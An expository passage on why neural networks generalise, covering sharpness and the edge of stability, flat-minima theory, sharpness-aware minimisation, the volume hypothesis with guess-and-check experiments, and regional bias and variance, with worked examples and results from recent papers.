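Training with small batches keeps the curvature lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive how much lower by adding gradient noise to the equation for x. If the noise along the steepest direction has variance σ², each step multiplies the average of x² by (1 + ηy)² and adds η²σ². The average can stay at 2α/β only if the multiplication shrinks it by as much as the noise adds. This requires a negative y, and for small steps the solution is

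y = −ηβσ²/(4α).

The variance σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap between the curvature and 2/η should also be. *Why Stochastic Gradient Descent Stops Just Short of the Edge*, a companion article by Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), tests this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with eleven batch sizes from 50 to 2,500. The gap scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27; the predicted power was −1. For a convolutional network with 2/η = 200, the gap was about 70 at a batch size of 50. The same network never reached the edge when trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue peaked at about 95 and then fell to about 15 for every batch size.

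With small batches, a different quantity settles at 2/η, which Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) call Batch Sharpness in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. It is the average curvature of the loss on a single batch, measured along that batch's gradient, so it describes the surface on which SGD takes each step. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that with small batches and a momentum coefficient of m, Batch Sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η, which is a tenth of the usual limit at the common value of 0.9. With full batches, more momentum instead allows more curvature.

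These results explain why small batches and large steps lead to flatter solutions. Liao and colleagues say that their theory does not settle whether flatter solutions are better.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a network can compute the same function at a flat minimum and at a sharp one. For example, if a ReLU unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input.

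A network with one such unit, trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, has loss (ab − 1)²/2 for positive a. Every pair with ab = 1 is a global minimum. At these minima, the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The two networks make identical predictions, so they generalise equally well. Yet with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent could stay at the first minimum but not at the second.

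Dinh and colleagues proved that this defeats most of the usual measures in ReLU networks:

- Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian as large as one likes at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In deep networks it can do the same to many eigenvalues at once.
- The size of the connected region with low loss, which is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, is infinite for every minimum. In the example, the region where ab is within 1% of 1 runs along the curve ab = 1 without end, and its area is infinite.
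- The measure used by Keskar and colleagues can also be made large. If one shrinks the first layer until its weights are smaller than the search radius, the search includes a network whose first layer is zero, and such a network gives the same output for every input.

They could not prove the same for a version of the last measure that searches only a random subset of directions. Keskar and colleagues had also used that version, and again found that large-batch minima were much sharper.

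The description-length argument holds up against this objection only if we account for the prior. Rescaling the prior and the posterior together does not change the divergence between them, so the PAC-Bayes guarantee stays the same. The same rescaling can change flatness, because flatness depends only on the weights.

Dinh and colleagues showed that functions that generalise well can have sharp minima, but not that those that generalise badly can have very flat ones. Suppose the target in the example is c instead of 1. Every minimum then has ab = c, and rescaling the weights cannot reduce a² + b² below 2c, the value it takes when a and b are equal. A step size of 0.1 therefore excludes every function with a slope above 10. A limit on curvature thus restricts which functions a network can compute, but this leaves open whether the remaining functions generalise.

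### What flatness guarantees in ReLU networks

Flat minima largely do generalise for networks with one hidden layer, one input and squared loss. Dan Qiao and colleagues proved in 2024 that the generalisation gap of stable minima goes to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, even if the labels are noisy. Away from the ends of the input range, the error in estimating the true function falls as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate for the functions they considered.

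Liang and colleagues extended the analysis to inputs with d dimensions and found a much weaker guarantee. Write the network as a sum of ReLU units, each with a direction of length 1, a threshold and a size |aⱼ|, plus a linear function. If the inputs lie within a distance R of the origin, every stable minimum satisfies

Σⱼ |aⱼ|gⱼ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where L is the training loss, here half the mean squared error. The factor gⱼ depends mainly on the square of the share of training inputs to which the unit responds. (For a unit that responds to most inputs, it depends on the share to which the unit does not respond, since a unit that is always active only adds a linear function.) Other things being equal, a unit that responds to 1% of the inputs can be 2,500 times as large as one that responds to half of them.

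In one dimension, the units that escape the limit respond only near the ends of the range. In many dimensions, there is much more room for such units. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, a unit with its threshold at distance t from the centre has a factor of about (1 − t)^(d+2). For a threshold halfway out, the factor is 1/8 in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten. The number of separate caps that fit on the surface of the ball also grows exponentially with the dimension.

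Liang and colleagues used these caps to prove that the weakness is real. They put one unit in each cap, made it tall enough to matter, and let it point either up or down. All the resulting functions satisfy the limit on curvature, but nobody can tell which way a unit points without an example from its cap.

For some distributions, the generalisation gap of the worst stable minimum therefore falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). In ten dimensions, halving this lower bound takes 2^5.5, or about 45, times as much data. The proven upper bound on the gap falls much more slowly, as n^(−1/(2d+2)) ignoring logarithms, and halving it in ten dimensions takes about 4 million times as much data. For solutions that minimise the loss with weight decay, the gap falls as n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The lower bound for stable minima falls more slowly than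 this only above seven dimensions.

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, gradient descent reached a bad stable minimum, which a lower bound for the worst one does not guarantee. The comparison mentioned earlier used a network with 2,048 hidden units and 512 examples in ten dimensions. The true function was linear, and the label noise had variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no penalty, the largest eigenvalue oscillated around 2/η, about 2.2, as expected at the edge of stability. Each unit ended up responding to at most 10% of the examples, but the weights stayed large, an effect Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. The error was 1.105. A network that reproduced all the noise would have an error of about 1, so this solution was flat and almost completely overfitted. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055.

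That comparison changes the step size and the penalty together. Other runs in five dimensions partly separate them, and in those runs larger steps made more of the units respond to only a few examples. As the number of training examples n grew from 32 to 512, the error in five dimensions fell roughly as n^(−0.1) without a penalty and faster than n^(−0.5) with weight decay. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data at the first rate and at most 4 times as much at the second.

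The theory covers networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a ball. Photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images, so the rates may be too pessimistic for them. But a limit on average curvature puts little restriction on a unit that few examples activate, and this mechanism does not depend on the exact shape of the data.

### Flatness under logistic loss

The one-dimensional guarantee also depends on the loss. With squared loss, a network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that this is false for logistic loss. They took n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and gave them any labels whatever. For every γ there is a network that outputs γ on the positive examples and −γ on the negative ones, with a largest eigenvalue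 of order

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

With 100 examples and γ = 20, this is about 0.0004, up to a constant factor. If the labels are random, the network has memorised noise at an extremely flat minimum.

Logistic loss levels off for confident predictions. Its curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label, and at an output of 20 this is about two billionths. Greater confidence therefore makes the loss flatter even if the predicted labels stay the same. This probably explains the fall to 15 in Liao and colleagues' cross-entropy experiment, since the training loss there quickly approached zero. A difference in flatness between two classifiers may also reflect only how long each was trained.

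Qiao and Wang did prove a guarantee for part of the input range, between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the true label is uncertain. Within that range, flat solutions that already generalise to some extent have close to the best possible error, but flatness gives no guarantee outside it.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima are better, one can train for flatness directly. Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed replacing the training loss with the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights,

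max L(w + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ r.

In the example with one ReLU unit, with r = 0.1, the loss can rise to only about 0.01 from (1, 1). From (10, 0.1), raising b to 0.2 doubles the output and gives a loss of 0.5. The new objective is therefore much lower at the first minimum, although both minima compute the same function.

Finding the worst v exactly is too expensive for a network. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it by moving a distance r in the direction of the gradient, computing a second gradient there, and applying that gradient to the original weights:

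w → w − η∇L(w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖).

Andreyev and Beneventano report that methods designed to find flat minima have performed well on various tasks, but it is less clear that flatness is the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three kinds of behaviour in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, depending on the data and the architecture. In some cases, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and so do the algorithms that minimise sharpness. In the rest, some of the flattest solutions fail but the algorithms still succeed, so something other than low sharpness must lead them to good solutions.

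Schliserman and colleagues found that flat minima can fail to generalise even under more favourable conditions. They considered smooth, convex, non-negative losses, and counted a minimum as flat with radius ρ only if the training loss is zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it. In this setting, a flat minimum can have a population risk that does not shrink as the data grow, while a sharp minimum of the same problem generalises optimally.

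A modified version of the earlier coin-flip problem shows how this can happen. If an example has a 1 in some position and the weight there exceeds 0.1, that position adds the square of the excess to the loss. Otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose no training example has a 1 in some position. Setting that weight to 1.1 and all others to 0 gives a training loss of zero, and the loss stays at zero within a distance of 0.1. But the population risk is 1/2, because half of all new examples have a 1 in that position. Setting every weight to exactly 0.1 gives zero loss on all possible examples, but this minimum has no flat ball around it, because raising the weight on any position where a training example has a 1 raises the loss. The loss is flat around the bad solution partly because the training loss does not depend on one of its weights.

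Schliserman and colleagues also proved that algorithms can end up at such minima. Gradient descent on the worst-case objective finds a flat minimum, with an error that shrinks as 1/T over T steps if r is about ρ. But if r exceeds ρ, the population risk can be of order η²(r − ρ)²T. At the largest step size that is safe for ordinary gradient descent, an excess of r over ρ of order 1/√T is enough for a constant risk. After 10,000 steps, that is an excess of order 0.01. SAM can have a similar risk, of order η²r²T when ρ is zero, and may not reach a flat minimum. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally in this setting. These results are worst cases on specially constructed problems, so they do not contradict SAM's practical record, but they rule out any general proof that flat minima of smooth convex losses generalise.

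### Whether SGD prefers flat minima

The limit of 2/η is only an upper bound on sharpness. It doesn't determine whether SGD moves towards flatter minima once sharpness is below that bound, and two papers from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about this.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD prefers small gradient fluctuations. Earlier work had shown that SGD with small steps behaves approximately as if it minimised

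L(w) + (η/4) · (average of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²),

where L_B is the loss on a random batch. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, but the gradients of single batches are not, because no setting of the weights matches all the noisy labels. Among minima with the same training loss, SGD therefore drifts towards those with the smallest batch gradients.

Whether those minima are flat depends on the noise. Suppose a network has several outputs and squared loss, with independent label noise. Near a good fit, the trace of the Hessian is the sum of the outputs' sensitivities to the weights. The fluctuation is the same sum with each sensitivity multiplied by that output's noise variance. If all outputs are equally noisy, the flattest minimum also has the smallest fluctuation. If one output is much noisier, SGD favours weights that make that output insensitive, even if the quieter outputs become more sensitive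 and the minimum sharper.

Xu and colleagues solved this exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. If a very deep network has two outputs, and the noise in one has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, their formula gives a trace about 3 times its minimum. At a ratio of 100, the trace is about 25 times its minimum. Switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. Uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Text has this kind of imbalance, because words such as "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. The theory assumes small steps and does not explain the edge of stability.

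In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend the older view. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved it at various times, and continued training from each saved copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, each copy descended into the nearest valley. Copies saved later reached flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a certain point. Copies saved after that point all ended up misclassifying nearly the same test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that SGD moves between valleys early in training and then freezes into one of them. Larger steps and smaller batches postponed the freezing and led to flatter solutions.

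The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues study hops between separate valleys early in training, while Xu and colleagues study movement among connected minima with equal loss. Yang and colleagues also explain the hops with a model that assumes gradient noise is strongest where the curvature is highest. Xu and colleagues drop this assumption, which holds if all outputs are about equally noisy. SGD may therefore favour flat minima on balanced data such as MNIST and sharper ones on data with uneven noise. Neither result is strong evidence about generalisation. Test accuracy varied only weakly across the settings that Yang and colleagues tried, although their flatness measure changed.

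### When the flattest solutions generalise

The most positive recent result concerns only the flattest solutions. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study Gaussian inputs with a target that depends on only a few directions of the input. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or similar units, wide enough to interpolate the data, and measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

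One way to deal with the rescaling objection is to give each network the flattest scaling that leaves its function unchanged, which in the one-unit example is a = b. If the ReLU units are written with incoming weights of length 1, the trace at the flattest scaling is proportional to √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. It therefore depends on the function's units and not on how the weights are divided between layers.

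An interpolating network whose hidden units point away from the directions that matter fails on new data, and its trace is at least about √n times the lowest possible order, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of roughly 100, and no rescaling can remove it. In contrast, every interpolating network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a population risk that approaches the best possible as the data grow.

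The second result needs labels with almost no noise. For a network with m hidden units trained on n examples, the standard deviation of the noise must shrink faster than 1/√(mn). With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, 1/√(mn) is about 0.00007, for a signal of order 1. The target must also be a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction in the input, and a small network of the same kind must be able to approximate it very closely. In experiments with 500 examples, the flattest solutions generalised for most of the targets that meet these conditions, but not when a ReLU network learned a target made of one ReLU unit.

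Vardhan and colleagues note that the counterexamples of Wen and colleagues and of Schliserman and colleagues rely on discrete inputs, such as zeros and ones, and on events that are very unlikely with Gaussian inputs. The results of Liang and colleagues differ in another way, because they cover every solution below the ceiling set by the step size, with substantial label noise, and many of those solutions are far from the flattest. Gradient descent at the edge of stability keeps the largest eigenvalue near 2/η, which may be well above the lowest value at which the network could fit the data. Using the positive result to explain why SGD works would also require showing that training gets close to that lowest value.

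## Whether the optimiser or the architecture selects good solutions

Explanations based on margins or flatness assume that the training procedure picks good solutions out of the many that fit the training data. But good solutions may be so common that almost any procedure would find one. An algorithm called guess and check can test this. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and repeats until one does. Nothing in the algorithm favours wide margins or flat minima, so if its networks do well on new data, the cause must be the architecture and the prior, which here is the distribution the weights are drawn from.

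The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that do not. If good solutions made up 99% of that volume, guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, would return a good solution 99% of the time, and SGD would need no special bias towards them.

### Experiments with guess and check

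*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Guess and check set each weight to a random number between −1 and 1. The networks it found did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss, even though LeNet can fit such a training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

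Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights, computed the loss, and compared only networks whose losses fell into the same narrow range. They acknowledged that without this restriction SGD would do much better, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses. If SGD helps by finding solutions with lower rescaled loss, this comparison does not measure that benefit.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD's advantage over guess and check depended on how the weights were initialised. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed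 about the same.

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network labels the training data correctly, the loss is nearly zero and the gradient is so small that SGD practically stops. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check in this way, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change the class that these networks predict.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them. In this setting, solutions as good as SGD's make up only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data.

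Wider networks generalised better with SGD but about equally well with guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess and check and either worse or no better with SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They found the same pattern in a fully connected network and a small ResNet, but no experiment used more than 32 training images. Coin flips match 32 binary labels about once in 4 billion tries, and each further image doubles the number of tries.

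### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images in ten classes by estimating the volumes instead of using guess and check. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so that a volume is a number of weight settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts moves to combinations that seem rarer and often rejects moves to more common ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are accurate. Guess and check would most likely produce the test accuracy that is most common among settings that fit all the training images.

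The table gives test accuracies (%) for the simplest of the three networks, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures. Full-batch training computes each gradient on the whole training set.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Small-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
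| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, full-batch training's lead over random sampling fell from 30 points to 14 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The lead also fell overall in the deeper and wider networks, with some exceptions between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues think this decline reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), which used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as or better than those trained with SGD.

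The trend is less clear in the error ratios. With 30 MNIST images, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks from full-batch training, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random sampling clearly improves with more data, but these experiments do not show that the optimiser stops mattering.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, using 10,000 training images from MNIST. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Guess and check, which draws weights from a prior and keeps only those that fit the data, samples from a Bayesian posterior very slowly. They replaced it with a Gaussian process, a faster calculation that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to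 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions.

Across a million samples from each method, the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods produced 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of good generalisation and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

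This agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Two methods that each misclassify about two images in 100 will often produce the same function if they tend to get the same images wrong. The Gaussian process also describes infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical ones. Still, the similar error rates are evidence that a random solution can be good when there is enough data.

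### Training without gradient noise

Some researchers think networks trained with SGD generalise because of the noise from its random batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
|---|---|---|
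| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise similar settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68 |

The penalty is the batch-gradient term that SGD with small steps already approximately minimises. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of 32 images, so it added no randomness. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD hardly changed accuracy.

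Training still used random crops and mirror images. To remove this last source of randomness, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient did not close the gap.

The experiment shows that gradient noise is unnecessary for this task, but it doesn't show that the optimiser is unimportant. Although limiting the gradient's length had already brought the training loss close to SGD's, adding the penalty and larger steps still reduced the error from 6.2% to 4.3%. These changes replaced an implicit preference of SGD with an explicit one.

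Comparisons with other optimisers give mixed results. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained one image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and 2 others, and every version generalised far better than a linear model. But *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that L-BFGS, which uses curvature estimates to choose its steps, can reach a much lower training loss than SGD yet generalise poorly.

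### Why random networks can be simple

If guess and check generalises at all, random weights must favour some functions over others. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this preference in untrained networks. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting pattern was. One measure splits the pattern into waves and gives a higher score when more of it consists of short waves.

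Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple, slowly varying functions, even with many layers or large weights. This tendency is called a simplicity bias. ReLU networks can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that a random draw is unlikely to produce. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, and connections that skip layers reduced complexity or made it less sensitive to the weights. The width of the networks did not affect complexity.

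Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards slowly varying functions. Gradient descent could train the network, but the result was practically useless on new data. So gradient descent does not make every architecture generalise. A bias towards simplicity does not always help, because some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, require a complex function.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same, and found that this volume is smaller for networks that overfit.

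### Embedding a small network in a large one

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that guess and check generalises for ReLU networks if a much smaller network could explain the data and there are enough examples. The large network has D layers of W units, and each of its weights is a uniform random number between −M and M. A network fits the data if its outputs are within a tolerance τ of all the training targets. The proof assumes that some small network, with d layers of w units, approximates the true function to within τ/2 on every input.

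The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. First add layers to the small network that pass its values along, so that it also has D layers. In each layer of the large network, let w units copy the small network and call the other W − w units spare. The large network then computes nearly the same function under three conditions:

- The weights between copying units are close to those of the small network.
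- The weights from copying units to spare units are close to zero.
- Each spare unit has a bias close to −M, the most negative value allowed.

A spare unit in the first layer receives only the network's inputs, and its weights on those must also be close to zero. The negative bias then makes its sum negative, so its output is exactly zero. In each later layer, the spare units receive nothing from earlier spare units and almost nothing from the copying units, so they output zero too. The weights on a spare unit's outgoing connections can therefore have any value.

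A layer has W² weights between units, and only about wW of them have to meet a condition. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, 99% of the weights are free. Over all D layers, about wWD weights are restricted. If each has to fall within a fraction 1/q of its range, a random draw meets all the conditions with probability about q^(−wWD). Every such draw fits the training data, so at least about this fraction of the weight space fits the data.

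Now consider a bad network, whose output is off by more than τ on at least a fraction t of new inputs. The chance that it fits n independent training examples is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). Averaged over training sets, bad networks that fit the data therefore take up at most a fraction e^(−tn) of the weight space. Guess and check returns one of them with probability of at most about

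e^(−tn) / q^(−wWD) = e^(wWD ln q − tn).

This is below δ if t is larger than (wWD ln q + ln(1/δ))/n. Small copying errors can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network needs its weights copied more precisely, and ln q grows in proportion to d. The error rate is therefore of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of inputs and outputs.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues had used a similar argument in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) for weights that take only a few possible values. With continuous weights, an exact copy has probability zero, so Madhow and Wang had to show that approximate copies work too.

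The rate improves on a count of all W²D weights if W is much larger than wd, but it gives no useful numerical guarantee. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000, D = 5, ten inputs between −1 and 1, M = 1 and τ = 0.01, the network has about 4 million weights, and wWD ln q is about 2.8 million by the paper's formula. Even without the extra constant factor, the bound is vacuous for fewer than 2.8 million examples.

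Madhow and Wang also allow m of the training labels to be wrong. They extend the small network with units that produce a narrow spike at each mislabelled point, so that it fits the noisy data and the same argument applies. The bound on the error rate becomes of order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, this bound contains a term of order Wε that does not shrink with more data, as in tempered overfitting. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, that term alone is far above 100%.

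### Matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which greater width makes guess and check fail. The task is to recover a matrix, or table of numbers, from a limited number of measurements. In the simplest case, each measurement reveals one entry. The model represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without nonlinear functions between them. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows.

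In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the top row is 1, 2 and the second row begins with 3, the missing entry must be 6. Guess and check fills in that entry correctly only if the random products that fit the three known entries tend to have rank close to one.

Very wide products do not generalise under guess and check. With two layers and no nonlinear function, each entry is a sum, over k hidden units, of products of two random weights. If the weights have mean zero and shrink suitably as k grows, the central limit theorem makes the entries jointly Gaussian. Because the entries are also uncorrelated, they are independent. The three known entries then contain no information about the fourth, which is a random number with mean zero. Alexander and colleagues prove that the advantage of guess and check over a draw that ignores the data is at most of order 1/√k. Gradient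 descent can still generalise in matrix factorisation, so the optimiser provably matters in this case.

Depth has the opposite effect. Each multiplication by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, until one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. For linear layers with a suitably normalised prior and a rank-one target, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure falls as 1/d for d layers. Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements agree with both results.

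### Whether the results conflict

Madhow and Wang prove that guess and check can generalise in wide networks, while Alexander and colleagues prove that width can stop it from generalising. The existence of a small explanation does not distinguish the two cases, since a rank-one table is the product of a column and a row, which is a linear network with a single hidden unit.

A more important difference is that Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed as the network grows (a 5-by-5 table has only 25 independent entries to measure), whereas Madhow and Wang's bound is useful only if the number of examples is well above wdWD. With fixed data, their bound becomes vacuous as W grows, so it is compatible with results no better than chance.

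Under the counting argument, a random network can fit the data because it contains a copy of the small network or because its outputs happen to match the targets. The probability of containing a copy is about q^(−wWD), which falls as the network gets wider. The probability of a chance match falls with every additional example. Most fits are therefore chance matches when the network is wide and examples are few, while most come from copies when there are many examples. This may explain Pakman and colleagues' finding that random networks do better with more data, although they used binary weights and did not test this explanation.

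The prior and the activation matter too. Alexander and colleagues shrink the weights as the width grows, which keeps the size of the outputs stable. Madhow and Wang keep the range of the weights fixed, so typical outputs grow with width and a chance match to a target becomes less likely. The width theorem covers only activations whose output changes sign when their input does, such as linear units and tanh. ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes entries in the same row of the table correlated. The known entries then contain information about the missing ones even at infinite width, so the proof does not carry over. Alexander and colleagues did not test ReLU in their experiments.

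Infinite width did not hurt generalisation in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, where the Gaussian process had an error of only 1.61%. This is probably because images of the same digit overlap, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images. Each column of the table, by contrast, corresponds to an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so no two inputs overlap.

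The findings on depth differ because the studies used different targets. In matrix factorisation, depth pushes random solutions towards rank one, which is what the target requires. Depth had no such advantage on Peleg and Hein's image classes, and random networks with more layers were less likely to fit them.

### Trusting a trained network

If the volume hypothesis holds for a task, a developer has some reason to expect good results from any procedure that samples widely from the solutions that fit the training data. The hypothesis does not rule out bad results from a procedure that starts near a bad solution, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with random labels. Madhow and Wang's theorem makes the expectation precise, but it depends on the existence of a small network that approximates the true function. A developer cannot establish that from the training data alone, because a small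 network that fits the examples may still be wrong on other inputs.

When training examples are few, the details of training deserve as much scrutiny as the architecture. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the scale of the starting weights shifted SGD's test accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, with zero training error in both cases. A good test result for one training recipe is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same architecture and data. Geiping and colleagues' results suggest that developers need not distrust a network just because it was trained with a large batch, provided they retune the other settings and test it again.

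## Underfitting and overfitting in different regions of the input

A network with good average accuracy can still underfit some kinds of input and overfit others. Training examples are usually plentiful in some regions of the input and scarce in others, labels are noisier in some places, and the right answer may change slowly in one region and quickly in another. Yet developers choose one architecture, one weight penalty and one stopping time for the whole network.

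### Bias and variance at a single input

Suppose a network predicts a number. Let g(x) be the average true label at input x, σ²(x) the variance of the label noise there, and f_S(x) the prediction of a network trained on a random training set S. Write f̄(x) for the average of f_S(x) over all training sets. The expected squared error on a new label y at x is

E[(f_S(x) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f_S(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ²(x).

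The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the noise, which no model can remove. A model underfits at x if its bias there is large, and overfits if its variance there is large. The squared bias and variance of the whole model are averages over x, so both can be moderate even if the bias is large in one region and the variance is large in another.

A very simple method shows why one setting may not suit every region. Predict the label at x by averaging the labels of all training examples within a distance h. If there is one input dimension with ρ examples per unit length, the average includes about 2hρ labels, so its variance is σ²/(2hρ). If g has second derivative g″ near x, averaging shifts the prediction by about g″h²/6. The error without the noise term is therefore about

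(g″)²h⁴/36 + σ²/(2hρ),

which is smallest when h⁵ = 9σ²/(2ρ(g″)²). Sparse or noisy data call for a wide window, and a sharply bending target calls for a narrow one. A network has no explicit window, but its size, weight penalty and training time play a similar role.

One can estimate part of a network's variance at an input by training several networks and comparing their outputs there, even without knowing the right answer. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks with a perfect fit to the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. If all the networks share a training set, the comparison leaves out the variance from the choice of examples.

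### A slow curve beside a fast one

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, gave a simple demonstration of regional overfitting. Their target is

y = −cos(x) for 0 ≤ x < π, and y = cos(3(x − π)) for π ≤ x ≤ 2π,

plus noise. The training set has 5 evenly spaced points on the left half and 15 on the right.

The right half oscillates three times as fast and has three times as many points, so both halves have five points per half-wave, but they still need different amounts of smoothing. At the peaks, the second derivative is nine times as large on the right. By the formula above, the best window there is narrower by a factor of (9² × 3)^(1/5) = 3. Using the left half's window on the right would multiply the squared bias by 81, and using the right half's window on the left would triple the variance.

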